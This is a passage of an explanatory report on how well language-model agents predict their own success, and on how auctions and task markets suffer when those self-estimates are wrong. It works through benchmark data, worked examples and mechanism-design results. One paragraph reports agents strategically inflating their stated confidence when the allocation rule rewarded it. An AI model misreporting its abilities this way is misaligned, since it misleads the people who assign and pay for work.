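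Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially in the Claude family, though Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. Newer models therefore came closer to contractor A, which could predict how often it would succeed but not on which bugs. Even on τ-bench, most models would have gained almost nothing by skipping the cases they were least confident about, while Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have gained modestly. The AUROC formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, which may have lowered some of the discrimination scores.

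Their work on τ-bench also shows that a model can look overconfident because it solved a case but was marked wrong, a problem that could affect every test of this kind. Of the 50 original airline cases, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys, and the models' calibration improved markedly when Rabanser and colleagues left these out. Faulty marking could explain some of the overconfidence in software repairs too. But to account for all of GPT-5.2-Codex's 35-point gap before its attempts, the tests would have to reject correct repairs in at least 35% of the tasks.

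The newest advance estimates, from October 2026, are in *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which compared GLM-5.2, a large open model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for command-line work. The researchers gave each model only the text of a command-line task and asked for its probability of success. They averaged five estimates per task and compared the average with the results of 32 attempts, which removes much of the luck that affects single-attempt tests.

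| | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: average estimate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 were all overconfident on both TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the weakest model was the most overconfident. Qwen3.5-9B gave higher estimates than Tmax-9B, though it succeeded less often. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder set, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21, but a manager would get a slightly better score of 0.20 by assuming GLM-5.2's average success rate for every task.

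The estimates for individual tasks were sometimes good and sometimes useless. For a task called mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times. For token-auth-websocket, both models estimated 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Suvarna and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear which case is more typical.

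The prompt also left out which scaffold the model would work in. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on TBLite ranged from 25% to 43% across four scaffolds, so it could not have known its exact chance of success without that information. But its average estimate of 80% was far too high for any of the four.

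## How a wrong self-estimate sends a task to the wrong agent

When a model estimates its chance of success at 80% but succeeds 42% of the time, the error does harm only if a manager acts on it. The amount of harm depends on how well the other contractors could have done the task. Fradkin and Krishnan describe a simple market with two agents, a strong one and a cheap one, which makes it possible to calculate this harm.

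### Two agents that know what they can do

Suppose a completed task is worth 10. The strong agent spends 4 on every attempt and can solve 80% of tasks, while the cheap agent spends 1 and can solve 50%. Whether one agent can solve a task is independent of whether the other can. Both agents can therefore solve 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the tasks. Only the strong agent can solve another 40%, only the cheap agent can solve 10%, and neither can solve the remaining 10%.

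A manager that knows only these averages has three simple options:

- Always using the strong agent yields 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 per task.
- Always using the cheap agent yields 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
- Running both and keeping whichever result works yields 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, because at least one of them succeeds on 90% of tasks.

Now suppose each agent knows before it bids whether it can solve the task. Every agent that can solve it bids its cost, the others do not bid, and the manager accepts the lowest bid.

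| Who can solve the task | Share of tasks | Who gets it | Value minus cost | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | Cheap agent | 9 | 3.6 |
| Only the cheap agent | 10% | Cheap agent | 9 | 0.9 |
| Only the strong agent | 40% | Strong agent | 6 | 2.4 |
| Neither | 10% | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The average is 6.9, which is 2.9 more than under any of the fixed rules. Compared with always using the strong agent, 1.3 of the gain comes from tasks that only the cheap agent can solve, 1.2 from using the cheap agent when both would succeed, and 0.4 from not attempting tasks that neither agent can solve.

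These figures are the combined gains of the manager and both agents, so the price does not affect them. They are calculated as if bidding is free, an attempt costs the same whether or not it works, and a failed attempt does no damage beyond its cost.

The independence assumption is generous, since the pairs of models that Ashuach and colleagues compared were both right or both wrong on most questions. If the strong agent could solve everything the cheap one can, the average would be 6.3 instead of 6.9. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that the market does at least as well as the three fixed rules no matter how the two agents' abilities overlap, as long as the task is worth more than either agent's cost. But their proof assumes that the agents know what they can do, and they acknowledge that real agents know less than this.

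### False claims and missed claims

Suppose the cheap agent bids on every task it can solve, but also on a share f of the tasks it cannot. Its bid is the lowest, so it wins all of these. When only the strong agent could have solved the task, the result is −1 instead of 6, a loss of 7. When neither could, the result is −1 instead of 0, a loss of 1. The average loss is

f × (0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × 1) = 2.9f,

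and the value falls to 6.9 − 2.9f. At f = 1 the cheap agent attempts every task, and the value is back to 4.

The opposite mistake is to stay out of a share g of the tasks it could have solved. If the strong agent can also solve the task, it takes over and the value is 6 instead of 9. If only the cheap agent could have solved it, nobody bids and the whole 9 is lost. The average loss is

g × (0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 9) = 2.1g.

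At g = 1 the cheap agent never bids, but the value is 4.8 rather than 4 because the strong agent still declines the tasks it cannot solve. A manager could get the same 4.8 by ignoring the cheap agent, and should do so if that agent bids on everything it can solve and on more than 72% of what it cannot, since 2.9f is then greater than 2.1.

If the cheap agent makes both mistakes, the losses add together. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to bid has f = g = 0.5, which gives 6.9 − 1.45 − 1.05 = 4.4, also worse than ignoring the agent.

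False claims by the strong agent are much less harmful. If it bid on everything, it would still lose to the cheap agent wherever the cheap agent bid, so it would waste its cost of 4 only on the 10% of tasks that neither can solve, an average loss of 0.4 per task. Overconfidence therefore does the most harm when the contractor with the lowest costs is the overconfident one. In Suvarna and colleagues' test, the most overconfident model was Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device.

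### Detecting the failure and trying again

So far a failed attempt has ended the matter. If the manager can detect the failure and offer the task to the strong agent, a false claim costs only the cheap agent's wasted attempt. When only the strong agent can solve the task, the total is −1 + 6 = 5 instead of 6. When neither can, the strong agent declines and the total is −1 instead of 0. The loss falls from 2.9f to

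f × (0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.5f.

Even an agent that claims everything now reduces the value only to 6.4.

A retry also reduces the value of self-knowledge. Suppose neither agent knows anything about the particular task. The manager tries the cheap agent first and, if it fails, the strong one. Half the tasks end after the first attempt with a value of 9. For the other half, the first attempt costs 1 and the second yields 4 on average, for a net value of 3. The average across all tasks is 6. Perfect self-knowledge improves on this average by only 0.9, compared with 2.9 over the fixed rules.

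Fradkin and Krishnan's proof does not cover trying the cheap agent first and using the strong agent only if the cheap one fails. But a manager that can run both agents and keep the working result must be able to tell whether a result works, so it could also try them in turn. If it has time to wait for the first result, this is better than running both, because it avoids the strong agent's cost of 4 whenever the cheap agent succeeds.

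All this depends on the check. If the manager catches only a share d of the cheap agent's failures, the loss from false claims is

0.5f + 2.4f(1 − d),

where 2.4 is the average value that the strong agent would have added. With half the failures caught, the loss is 1.7f. For the date bug, a patch that passes the library's tests but breaks something they do not cover would count as an uncaught failure.

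Retrying doesn't fix missed claims. When the cheap agent wrongly declines to bid and the strong agent succeeds, the manager sees a good result and can't tell that the cheap agent would have delivered it for 3 less. When nobody bids, there is no failed attempt to detect. With reliable checks, underconfidence can therefore cost more than overconfidence. At equal rates, missed claims cost 2.1 and false claims cost 0.5.

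### Bias that all contractors share

When a contractor states its probability of success instead of only choosing whether to bid, its error can be small or large, and small errors often don't change who gets the task. Suppose the strong agent has an 80% chance of completing a task and the cheap agent has a 30% chance. Their surpluses, the expected value of the attempt minus its cost, are 4 and 2. If the strong agent states its chance accurately, the cheap agent can overstate its own by up to 20 percentage points without changing the award. If the cheap agent states 60%, its apparent surplus rises to 5 and it wins. The true surplus is then 2 instead of 4, an allocation loss of 2.

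What changed the award was the difference between the two agents' errors. If the strong agent had exaggerated too and claimed to be certain of success, its apparent surplus would have been 6, and it would still have won. A bias that all contractors share can nevertheless make the manager assign a task it should leave alone. Take a harder task, where the true chances are 30% and 5%:

| Stated chances (strong, cheap) | Apparent surplus: strong | Apparent surplus: cheap | Break-even price: strong | Break-even price: cheap |
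|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 30%, 5% | −1 | −0.5 | 13.33 | 20 |
| Both 20 points too high: 50%, 25% | 1 | 1.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Both doubled: 60%, 10% | 2 | 0 | 6.67 | 10 |

With the true figures, a manager would leave this task unassigned, because both surpluses are negative and both prices are above 10. With either kind of inflation, the manager assigns it at an expected loss. When the contractors are all underconfident, worthwhile tasks go undone.

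The table also shows that "equal bias" can mean different things. Adding 20 points to both chances preserves the ranking by surplus but reverses the ranking by price, while doubling both chances reverses the ranking by surplus and preserves the ranking by price. A manager therefore needs to know what form a bias takes, and how its own rule combines chance and cost, before it can assume that a bias shared by all its contractors cancels out.

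In practice the biases are unequal. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2-Codex overstated its chances by 35 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 77, so a manager comparing their raw bids would have favoured Gemini just because it overstated more. *Agora* (2026) describes an auction among language-model agents. Without calibration, overconfident agents could win, and the auction scored lower than a single model on four benchmarks.

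### Calibrated bids that carry no information

If the cheap agent states 50% for every one of the original tasks, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, like contractor A. Its break-even price is 1/0.5 = 2 on every task, below the strong agent's 4. If the manager takes the lowest price, the cheap agent wins every task and the value is 4.

A manager does better if it sees each agent's chance of success and cost separately. It can then compare the cheap agent's expected surplus of 4 with the strong agent's surplus of 6 on tasks the strong agent knows it can solve. The strong agent gets those tasks, which are 80% of the total, and the cheap agent gets the rest, so the expected surplus per task is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6. The manager did not need a bid from the cheap agent, because the manager's own records would have supplied that agent's 50% chance of success. If the strong agent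 also states its average every time, the expected surplus falls back to 4 whichever agent the manager picks.

### Disappointment without a wrong award

A manager can get less than it expected from a contractor even when it has chosen as well as anyone could. Suppose ten contractors are all certain to complete a task worth 10 at a cost of 4, so that each is worth 6 to the manager. They estimate their own costs with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The manager picks the contractor with the lowest estimate, which on average appears to be worth 7.54 but is actually worth 6.

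James Smith (not the designer of the contract net) and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It occurs even when no contractor is overconfident. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that if estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will not, on average, turn out better than estimated. Its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

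The allocation loss here is zero, despite the disappointment of 1.54, because a manager with full information would also have got 6, whichever contractor it chose. Disappointment and allocation loss can even move in opposite directions. The next table has three contractors whose true values are spaced Δ apart, with errors of standard deviation 1. The disappointment and the chance of a correct choice come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, whose original disappointment figures were too low. The allocation loss follows from the same assumptions.

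| Distance Δ between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best | Average allocation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

Disappointment, the amount by which a winner falls short of its bid, is greatest when the contractors are equally good. Allocation loss, the amount lost by choosing the wrong contractor, is small when they are nearly equal, because a wrong choice makes little difference, and when they are far apart, because a wrong choice is rare. A manager therefore cannot infer its allocation loss from disappointment alone.

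The curse does cause a loss when the manager must decide whether to assign the task at all. Suppose the ten contractors are each truly worth −1, with the same errors as before. The best bid will look profitable on 82% of these tasks, and the manager will lose 1 every time it acts on that bid. Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically, by combining each one with what the decision maker expected beforehand.

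Their results assume independent errors. If two equally good contractors are each equally likely to estimate 1 too high or 1 too low, and their errors are independent, at least one is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate exceeds the truth by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If their errors are always identical, the average excess is zero. Contractors built on the same language model may share many of their errors, so a manager that collects ten bids from copies of one model should expect less of this curse, but also expect to learn less from the extra bids.

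### When winning is bad news

The winner's curse is an older, related problem that hurts the bidder. It arises when an item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. The bidder with the highest estimate wins, and it pays too much if it bid close to that estimate. To avoid this, a bidder has to estimate the item's value assuming everyone else estimated less, and allow for more error the more rivals it has.

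Language models are poor at this correction. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), they bid for such items in simulated sealed-bid auctions where the winner paid its own bid. Winners lost an average of 2.54 among four bidders, 4.40 among five, 5.46 among six and 5.55 among seven. The bidders were valuing an item, not their own skill, but a contractor faces a similar problem when part of a task's difficulty is the same for everyone.

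Suppose nine contractors give themselves a 40% chance of repairing the date bug and B gives itself 85%. If the repair involves a hidden complication that would trip up any of them, the nine low bids are a sign that B has overlooked it, but not if B has a skill the others lack. B cannot see the other bids before making its own, but it could allow for its tendency to win when it has overlooked something. The manager can see the other bids and use them to judge B's claim.

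### Truthful auctions and false beliefs

Several markets of language models are designed to elicit truthful bids. In *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026), for example, a provider does best by reporting its true cost per unit of work, whatever the others report. A provider may well know its cost, but the guarantee helps less when the bid concerns the chance of success, because a contractor can truthfully report only what it believes, and that belief may be wrong.

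Truthful payment rules address a real problem. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents systematically inflated their stated confidence when the allocation gave them strong reasons to, and did so much less under truthful rules once they had help working out what each report would earn them. But the researchers measured inflation against a stand-in for the agent's own belief, which they note is not the observable truth, so an agent could show no inflation and still be wrong about every task.

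Put the cheap agent into a second-price auction with a reserve price of 10, and suppose it sincerely believes it can solve everything. It bids 1 every time and wins. If it succeeds, it receives 4 when the strong agent has also bid and 10 when it has not. Under Porter and colleagues' rule it instead receives 10 for a success and nothing for a failure, and in both cases pays the surplus that the strong agent offered. The following averages are per task:

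| | Accurate self-knowledge, either rule | Cheap agent claims everything, second-price auction | Cheap agent claims everything, Porter and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap agent's profit | 2.1 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Strong agent's profit | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager's gain | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Total | 6.9 | 4 | 4 |

Under both rules, the overconfident agent truthfully reports a false belief, the awards are the same, and the same 2.9 is lost. The rules differ in who bears the loss. In the second-price auction, the overconfident agent's profit falls by only 0.5 and the strong agent loses all its business. Because the overconfident agent still makes a profit, bankruptcy would not remove it from the market. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, its profit falls by the full 2.9, so its owner has a strong reason to improve its estimates or withdraw it. If the owner withdraws it, the total rises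 to 4.8.

Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, adapt Porter and colleagues' rule to a market in which contractors misjudge their chances of success and the manager's check of the result is imperfect. Payment depends on the check, so a contractor's best bid depends on how likely it thinks it is to pass. A contractor with a cost of 1 and a true chance of 20% offers a surplus of 1. If it believes it will pass the check 85% of the time, it reports a surplus of 7.5, and that report is truthful in the sense of their theorem. The guarantee that a truthful contractor will not expect to lose money is also based on the contractor's own beliefs.

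Chen and colleagues' rule always picks the best contractor when beliefs and checks are accurate, but when both contain errors, they can prove only an upper limit on the loss. The errors sometimes offset each other, as when a contractor expects a strict check to be more lenient than it is and so bids close to its true surplus. The manager can also lose money because it pays for any work that passes. If the check passes results 10 percentage points more often than they are good, the manager loses 1 per task unless the runner-up's surplus is large enough to cover the loss.

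Their main theorem also assumes that a contractor can learn nothing from rival bids about its own chance of passing the check, which is false whenever the winner's curse applies. Chen and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, a contractor can gain only a limited amount by bidding untruthfully. If knowing the best rival bid would change a contractor's estimate by at most 5 percentage points on a task worth 10, the contractor can gain at most 0.5 by departing from its truthful bid.

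A contractor might instead know that it is unsure. In *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) study second-price auctions in which bidders know only a range for what an item is worth to them. In their example, one bidder has a range of 90 to 100 and optimistically bids 100, while another has a range of 100 to 110 and pessimistically bids the same. The tie goes to the first bidder. If the true values are 90 and 110, the item goes to the bidder who values it less, and the loss is 20, twice the width of either range. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for a single item as long as bidders bid within their ranges, and that no rule offering finitely many possible bids can guarantee a much smaller loss when there are many bidders.

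The possible loss is small when the ranges are narrow. Suppose each contractor can narrow its chance of success to a range 5 points wide, such as 60% to 65%. On a task worth 10, the range of values is then 0.5 wide, so the allocation loss cannot exceed 1. But this guarantee holds only if the true value lies inside the range. For a model that states 99% and succeeds 22% of the time, the range would have to be nearly 80 points wide, and the limit on the loss would then exceed the task's value.

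Chiesa and colleagues also prove that no rule can both make truthful reporting the best choice for every true value within a bidder's range and use the reports well. If truthful reporting is always best and the possible ranges overlap in a chain from low values to high ones, a bidder's chance of winning must be the same wherever its range lies in that chain. Giving the item to a random bidder meets this condition but ignores what the bidders know.

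Uncertainty about their own jobs can even give contractors a reason to misreport under a rule that otherwise makes honesty their best strategy. Feige and Tennenholtz discuss a scheduler that runs the shortest jobs first and stops each one after the time its owner reported. An owner who is unsure how long a short job will take will add a margin, so that the scheduler does not stop it just before it finishes. The owner of a long job may report a short time, because an honest report would leave the job unscheduled anyway. The scheduler may then start with the long jobs, stop each too early and finish none.

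*IEMAS* (2026) also promises truthful bidding in an auction for language-model agents. Its platform runs the auction using a model's predictions of each agent's cost, speed and performance, instead of relying on the bids alone.

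## April 2026: auctions built on the models' own estimates

In MarketBench, Fradkin and Krishnan tested how an auction works when it relies on the contractors' own estimates. They asked six models from the second half of 2025 to forecast their success and token use on 93 software repairs. They worked out what each model should bid if its forecasts were right, and compared the profit from those bids with that of a bidder that knew in advance which repairs it could make. In a separate experiment, the six models competed for 50 of the repairs.

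The repairs come from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of problems that users reported in about a dozen established Python projects, such as Django and SymPy. A repair counts as working if it passes the tests that come with the problem. Fradkin and Krishnan took the results from separate runs in a strong scaffold, which let the models test and revise their repairs.

### The forecasts

| Model | Success rate | Average estimate | Brier skill | Tokens used | Tokens forecast |
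|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | −0.111 | 55,969 | 1,801 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | +0.060 | 35,820 | 14,774 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | +0.018 | 53,085 | 18,333 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | −0.111 | 3,970 | 2,647 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | −0.195 | 25,036 | 2,909 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | −0.305 | 28,276 | 2,595 |

The success rates lie within about 5 percentage points of one another, while the average estimates span more than 31. Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of the repairs, but a manager that relied on their estimates would think Gemini far more reliable.

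Only the two Claude models predicted their results better than they would have by stating their overall success rate for every repair. The variation in GPT-5.2's estimates from one repair to the next did not help. If it had stated its average estimate of 63.2% every time, its Brier skill would have been −0.194, practically the same as its actual score. A manager could correct the average error by adding 17 points to every estimate, but the corrected estimates would be no better than assuming an 80.6% chance for every repair. GPT-5-mini would have scored −0.104 by always stating its average, so the variation made its estimates considerably worse.

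All six models forecast too few tokens, but Fradkin and Krishnan give conflicting figures for how far off the forecasts were. The paper's main text gives 0.02 as the median ratio of forecast to actual tokens across all models, while an appendix table gives 0.19. Their blog post, *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, gives 0.2 overall and 0.02 for Gemini alone. The averages above fit the blog post's figures better, since they imply ratios from 0.03 for Gemini to 0.67 for GPT-5.2-pro. Fradkin and Krishnan inferred actual token use from each model's bill and a blended price, so those counts are approximate.

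In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in eight models working on SWE-bench Verified. Every model underestimated its token use, even though it could explore the project before forecasting. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39.

Most of the tokens in such work are input, because an agent rereads the whole record of its work at every step, so the same text is billed repeatedly. Bai and colleagues found that models predicted their output token counts better than their input token counts. Gemini's forecast of 1,801 tokens would make sense if it covered only output.

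Part of the error is unavoidable because a model's token use varies between attempts at the same problem. When Bai and colleagues had each model attempt the same problem four times, the highest token count was about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times the lowest. The differences between models were more stable. Models that used more tokens on the 230 problems that all of them solved also used more on the 100 that all of them failed. A manager can therefore learn from its own records which contractors use more tokens.

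### From forecasts to bids

Fradkin and Krishnan did not ask the models to name a price. They calculated it for an auction in which the contractor receives the reserve price if its repair works, pays a penalty of $2 if it fails, and pays for its tokens in either case. With a stated chance of success p and a forecast token cost c, the contractor breaks even at

b = (c + 2(1 − p))/p.

For each repair they drew 100 reserve prices at random between $0 and $1, and the model won whenever the reserve was high enough to cover its bid. The average estimates, ignoring token costs, give these results:

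| | Stated chance | Bid | Reserves above the bid | Published win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | $0.15 | 85% | 84.6% |
| Accurate bidder | 80.6% | $0.48 | 52% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | $1.16 | 0% | 5.4% |

GPT-5.2 won a few auctions because its estimates varied. When tokens are free, a model's bid falls below $1 whenever it states a chance of success above two thirds, which GPT-5.2 occasionally did.

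The size of the penalty strongly affects these win rates. With a penalty of $0.50, the three bids would be $0.04, $0.12 and $0.29, and GPT-5.2 would win about 71% of the time. Fradkin and Krishnan report results for only one penalty and one range of reserves, so the gap between 84.6% and 5.4% partly reflects those choices.

Calculating the bids for the models also removed a step where they might have made mistakes. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small reasoning models the value of an item and a short menu of bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The models only had to pick the bid with the highest expected profit. In auctions where the winner pays its own bid, wrong answers made them earn 7–17% less than a calculator would have when they had to reason for 768 tokens. Several models recovered almost all of this loss when they could use up to 4,096 tokens and stop when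 they were ready.

### Profits, and a penalty that may be missing

The full-information profit in the next table is what a bidder earns if it knows which repairs it can make and declines the rest. All amounts are averages per repair.

| Model | Win rate | Profit expected from its own estimates | Realized profit | Full-information profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.077 | $0.080 | $0.260 |
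| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.062 | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.353 | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.005 | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.054 | $0.050 | $0.375 |

Overconfidence was very profitable on these figures. Gemini earned 77% of its full-information profit, while GPT-5.2 earned less than 2% of its own. But Gemini's realized profit is hard to reconcile with a $2 penalty for every failure.

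When Gemini bids 15 cents, it wins about 85% of auctions at an average price of 58 cents. If it succeeds at 80.6% of the repairs it wins, it receives about 39 cents per repair on offer and loses about 33 cents in penalties for the other 19.4%. That leaves 6.5 cents per repair on offer before token costs, compared with the published figure of 30.3 cents.

Gemini could have earned more than this by bidding high on the repairs it was going to fail, but it would have needed to predict those failures very accurately. Its receipts cannot exceed 40.3 cents, since it could make 80.6% of the repairs and the average reserve is 50 cents. To keep 30.3 cents, it could have paid the penalty in at most 5% of the auctions. Nearly all the auctions it lost would then have to have been for repairs it couldn't make, which is implausible for a model with negative Brier skill.

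Leaving out the penalty gives about 39 cents, which is too high. Crediting Gemini with the reserve minus its bid when it succeeds, and nothing when it fails, gives a closer figure of about 29 cents. That method gives the right average for a contractor with accurate estimates, because the bid already includes an allowance for penalties. Gemini's bid, however, allows for a 7.1% failure rate, not 19.4%. Fradkin and Krishnan don't give a formula for realized profit, so it is unclear whether they calculated it this way.

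If a contractor pays the full penalty, overconfidence reduces its earnings, though less than underconfidence does. Always bidding an accurate $0.48 earns about 11 cents per repair, while Gemini's average bid earns 6.5 cents and GPT-5.2's earns nothing. The accurate bid still earns only about a quarter of the 40 cents available with full information, because it reflects how often the contractor will fail but not on which repairs.

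The full-information profits also allow an estimate of how the token forecasts affected bidding. Claude Opus 4.5 would have earned 40 cents with free tokens, so its full-information profit of $0.260 implies a token cost of about 20 cents per repair. It forecast 41% of the tokens it actually used, or about 8 cents' worth. At a token cost of 8 cents, its average estimate gives a bid of $0.72 and a win rate of 28%, in line with the published 28.2%. The correct token cost would have raised the bid to $0.87 and cut the win rate to about 13%.

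Each auction had a single bidder, so Gemini's win rate means that its bid was usually below the reserve, not that it underbid the other five models. The simulation tests whether a contractor accepts suitable work at a suitable price, but it cannot measure the loss from choosing the wrong contractor.

### Six models competing for fifty repairs

The models did compete in the live experiment. Each contractor stated the payment it wanted for a working repair, which Fradkin and Krishnan call its ask, along with its chance of success and the time it expected to take. The manager valued every repair at 90 internal credits and gave each bid a score:

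score = p × (90 − ask) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost.

The highest positive score won, and the time only broke ties. The winner submitted one patch without running any commands or tests. If the patch failed, the manager could give a second and final attempt to a different contractor.

This rule strongly favours a confident contractor. Suppose Gemini and GPT-5.2 state their average estimates from the 93 repairs, and Gemini asks for 30 credits. The first term of Gemini's score is 0.929 × 60 = 55.7. To match it, GPT-5.2 would have to ask for less than 2 credits.

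Fradkin and Krishnan made the penalty proportional to 0.5 + p, where p is the stated chance of success, so that overconfident contractors would lose more when they failed. But when the manager compares bids, it multiplies the penalty by the stated chance of failure, 1 − p. The deduction is therefore proportional to (1 − p)(0.5 + p), which is 0.42 for GPT-5.2's estimate and only 0.10 for Gemini's. The heavier penalty applies only after an overconfident contractor has won the repair and failed.

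| Who attempts the repair | Scaffold | Repairs made, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the market, six models | Weak | 29 |
| The same market, run again | Weak | 23 |
| One of the six models, chosen by a central router | Weak | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 every time | Weak | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 every time | Strong | 37 |
| The best model for each repair, known in advance | Strong | 42 |

In its first run, the market made five more repairs than GPT-5.2 alone. Both succeeded on 18 repairs, only the market on 11, and only GPT-5.2 on 6. Fradkin and Krishnan report a p-value of 0.3, so chance could easily produce such a difference. The market also had an advantage unrelated to its bids: it could give the second attempt to a different model, while GPT-5.2 alone had to make both attempts. The market used 5.82 million tokens, compared with 4.37 million for GPT-5.2 alone.

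Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the market with a central router to separate the effect of bidding from the effect of having six models. For each repair, GPT-5.2-pro read the task and information about the contractors, including their model names, likely costs and reputations, and chose one. The router's choices led to 27 successful repairs, compared with 23 in the matched rerun of the market.

That rerun made six fewer repairs than the first market, which made 29 under nominally the same conditions. This difference is larger than the gap between the market and either alternative. The market beat both the router and GPT-5.2 alone in its first run but lost to both in its second. The two runs average 26 repairs. If results on different repair tasks are independent, each arrangement would need about 600 tasks to give an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 4 repairs in 50.

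Fradkin and Krishnan warn in the paper that any single test on 50 repairs is imprecise. They are less careful in their blog post, where they state that a central planner beat the market once they held the mix of models constant. The data are compatible with that, but also with the market doing slightly better.

They attribute the market's drop in the rerun mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more often and performed poorly. The scoring rule makes this plausible, because every repair that Gemini won and failed used up one of the two attempts, leaving at most one for a better contractor. But Gemini took part in the first run under the same rule, so it must have bid more aggressively or had worse luck in the second. Without a count of each model's awards and failures, it is hard to say how much of the drop Gemini caused.

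The scaffold mattered more than any of these ways to choose a contractor. GPT-5.2 alone made 13 more repairs in the strong scaffold, where always choosing the right model would have added only 5 more. In another test, GPT-5.2 ran in OpenAI's Codex software with a limit of 30 minutes per repair instead of 15, and succeeded on 35. It used 321 million tokens, or more than 6 million per repair, compared with an average of about 25,000 in the original forecasting test. No single token forecast could be right for both settings. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that contractors should eventually bid a schedule that lists their chance of success at each token budget.

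### Why some models underestimated themselves

GPT-5.2's underconfidence is surprising after the tests in which nearly every model overestimated itself. One possible reason is that SWE-bench Lite was easy for these models. Kaddour and colleagues tested close relatives of three of them, or the same models, on the harder SWE-bench Pro:

| | SWE-bench Lite: estimate | SWE-bench Lite: success | SWE-bench Pro: estimate | SWE-bench Pro: success |
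|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on Pro) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

Success was 46 to 59 percentage points lower on the harder repairs. Claude's average estimate was only 13 points lower, and the other two models' averages were higher. If a model's estimates stay between 60% and 80% whatever the difficulty, it will look underconfident on easy tasks and badly overconfident on hard ones. On SWE-bench Pro, the models seldom gave low estimates, even for repairs that failed. Across all of Kaddour and colleagues' methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher.

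Difficulty may not account for the whole contrast, because the two tests also used different prompts and scaffolds, and Kaddour and colleagues let the models inspect the project first. Difficulty also does not explain the results for Gemini, which was overconfident on both sets, or GLM-5.2, which estimated an 86% success rate on command-line tasks but achieved 73%.

The choice of scaffold can determine whether a model's estimate looks too low or too high. GPT-5.2's average estimate of 63% was too low for the strong scaffold, where the model made 74% of the 50 repairs in the live experiment. In the weak scaffold it made 48%, even with a second attempt, so the same estimate would have been too high. The comparison is approximate because the 63% is an average over all 93 repairs, but it fits the possibility that GPT-5.2 took "one attempt" to mean a single untested patch.

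Familiarity may also have contributed. The problems and their original repairs are public, so a model may have been trained on some of them and succeeded more often than it would on new problems of similar difficulty. Its estimate would be too low if it did not recognise the problem when forecasting.

A rerun with newer models would help to separate these explanations, but none appears to have come out by October 2026. The nearest later comparison is the auction in *Agora*, from July. *Agora* plots results for six agents, all of which were overconfident. The expected calibration error was 0.22 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.36 for Qwen3-14B. These agents were answering benchmark questions, so their results do not show whether newer models would still underestimate themselves on easy repairs.

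### A simulated labour market

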